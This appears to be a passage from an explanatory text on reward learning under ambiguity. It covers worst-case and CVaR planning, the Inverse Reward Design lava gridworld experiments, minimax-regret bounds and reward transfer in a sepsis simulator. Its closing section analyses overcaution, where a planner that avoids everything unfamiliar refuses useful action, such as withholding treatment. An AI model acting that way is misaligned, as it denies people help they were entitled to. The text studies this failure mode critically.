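The worst-case rule also becomes stricter as features are added. With 2,048 weights, the lowest reward inside the 95% ellipsoid is about 46 standard deviations below the mean, so almost every option scores very poorly. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, avoids this. For a Gaussian, it is 2.06 standard deviations below the mean regardless of the number of features. By this measure, the paved route scores 0.17 and is selected. Bajgar and colleagues mention this criterion as an option for a cautious apprentice.

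All of these rules depend on the prior scale σ₀. Three kilometres of gravel contribute a standard deviation of 3σ₀, which is 0.3 if σ₀ is 0.1 and 30 if σ₀ is 10. An analyst who chooses σ₀ only to make predicted choices believable therefore also sets how strongly the planner avoids everything the data never covered.

### The lava experiments

The best-known test of cautious planning under this kind of ambiguity is by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. The evidence in their problem is a reward function that a designer wrote with a particular training environment in mind. They treat it as a clue to what the designer wants. If the written weights w̃ lead to expected features φ̃ in the training environment, the probability that a designer with true weights w would write them is

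P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(βwᵀφ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. One of their approximations amounts to treating the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training. If that environment contains no lava, every weight on lava explains the written reward equally well, and the weight keeps its prior, just as gravel does for the cyclist.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot that crossed a grid to reach a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the easier conditions, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers per square whose distribution depended on the terrain, and no feature stood for lava. The designer's reward in the harder conditions came either from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target,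 or from a classifier trained to recognise those three. The researchers measured how often a run touched lava and reported the rates in charts.

The cautious robot avoided lava much more often than one that followed the written reward literally. It did about as well with the regression on raw observations as in the easier conditions. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because a classifier trained without examples of lava may label it as target.

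Another condition resembles the confounding of shade and quiet. Two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but in the test, lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as the target on both. The same caution would steer the cyclist away from a route with features (2, 0, 0). That route has the same mean reward as one with features (1, 1, 0), 1.21, but its standard deviation is 1.50 instead of 0.50.

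The robot planned for the worst of a set of weights sampled from the posterior. It did better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it took a single worst case for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because one sample is unlikely to contain a bad weight for every type of terrain.

They also found that cautious planning needs a reference point. Adding the same features to every option doesn't change the choice of a planner that uses the mean, but it can change the choice of a cautious one. Suppose the cyclist can take the paved route or a sunny, noisy gravel path with features (0, 0, 3), and the assistant scores each by its mean reward minus one standard deviation, relative to a reference. If the reference is a route with no features, the paved route scores 0.64 and the gravel path −3, so the assistant picks the paved route. If the reference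 is the gravel path, that path scores 0 and the paved route −1.94, so the assistant picks the gravel path. The second choice makes sense if she rides the gravel path every day and is known to be content with it. In the lava experiments, the average features from training worked best as the reference, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

### Measuring the worst case

These small gridworld experiments don't show how much reward an agent could lose because of the ambiguity in a given application. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows how to calculate this. The user specifies a loss for each combination of decision and true reward, then picks the decision whose largest loss over all rewards compatible with the data is smallest. The chosen decision's largest loss measures how uninformative the data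 are for the user's purpose. This measure refines the test by Skalse and colleagues, which determines only whether an ambiguity is harmless. For planning, a natural loss is the shortfall in a policy's return from that of the best policy under the same reward, which also removes the need for a reference point.

In the paper's example, Alice values three kinds of object, and the user wants to estimate how much more she values one policy than another. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence, some demonstrations and some comparisons, leave every difference from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The midpoint, 0.2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward could give an error of up to 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the evidence doesn't even establish which policy Alice prefers.

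Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no distribution over the compatible rewards. This protects the user from a bad prior but gives far-fetched rewards as much influence as plausible ones. When the worst case is unacceptable, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more evidence or, failing that, settling for a weaker guarantee.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses "minimax" in a different sense, for a calculation that reduces estimation error. The paper infers a reward from an expert in one environment and uses it to plan in another. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries into the planning. The paper's method solves both stages together, which removes the leading effect of that error.

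In a sepsis treatment simulator with scarce expert data, the joint method cut the mean squared error of the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74. But the resulting treatment policy hardly improved, as its shortfall from optimal fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

Neither method protects against a reward that fits the observed behavior but is wrong. Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity beforehand with an anchor action, which is giving no treatment in the simulator. Their plan therefore depends on that anchor being right.

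### When caution prevents useful action

A cautious planner that avoids everything unfamiliar may do nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The cyclist's reward weight on gravel is as likely to be positive as negative, so there is an even chance that an assistant that always avoids gravel will deprive her of something she enjoys. Almost every real situation is also new in some respect, and with thousands of features a strict worst-case rule may reject every option.

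One way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be the key to the problem. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines it with cautious planning. For the cyclist, one question about gravel is worth 0.56, about half the value of the paved route. Asking doesn't help when nobody is available to answer in time, or when the person asked doesn't know.

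Another reply is to be cautious only about differences between the available options. If every route includes three kilometres of gravel, the weight on gravel can't affect which route is best, and it cancels out of a rule based on each route's shortfall from the best one. A rule that penalises each route's own standard deviation would count uncertainty about that weight against every route and keep the cyclist at home.

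The reference point matters most when the agent can refuse to act. A cyclist can sensibly default to staying at home, but for an agent that treats sepsis, doing nothing can be fatal. Assigning zero reward to withholding treatment under every compatible set of weights would make the most dangerous option look safe. A cautious rule therefore needs evidence that its default is acceptable, which a zero-mean Gaussian prior doesn't supply.
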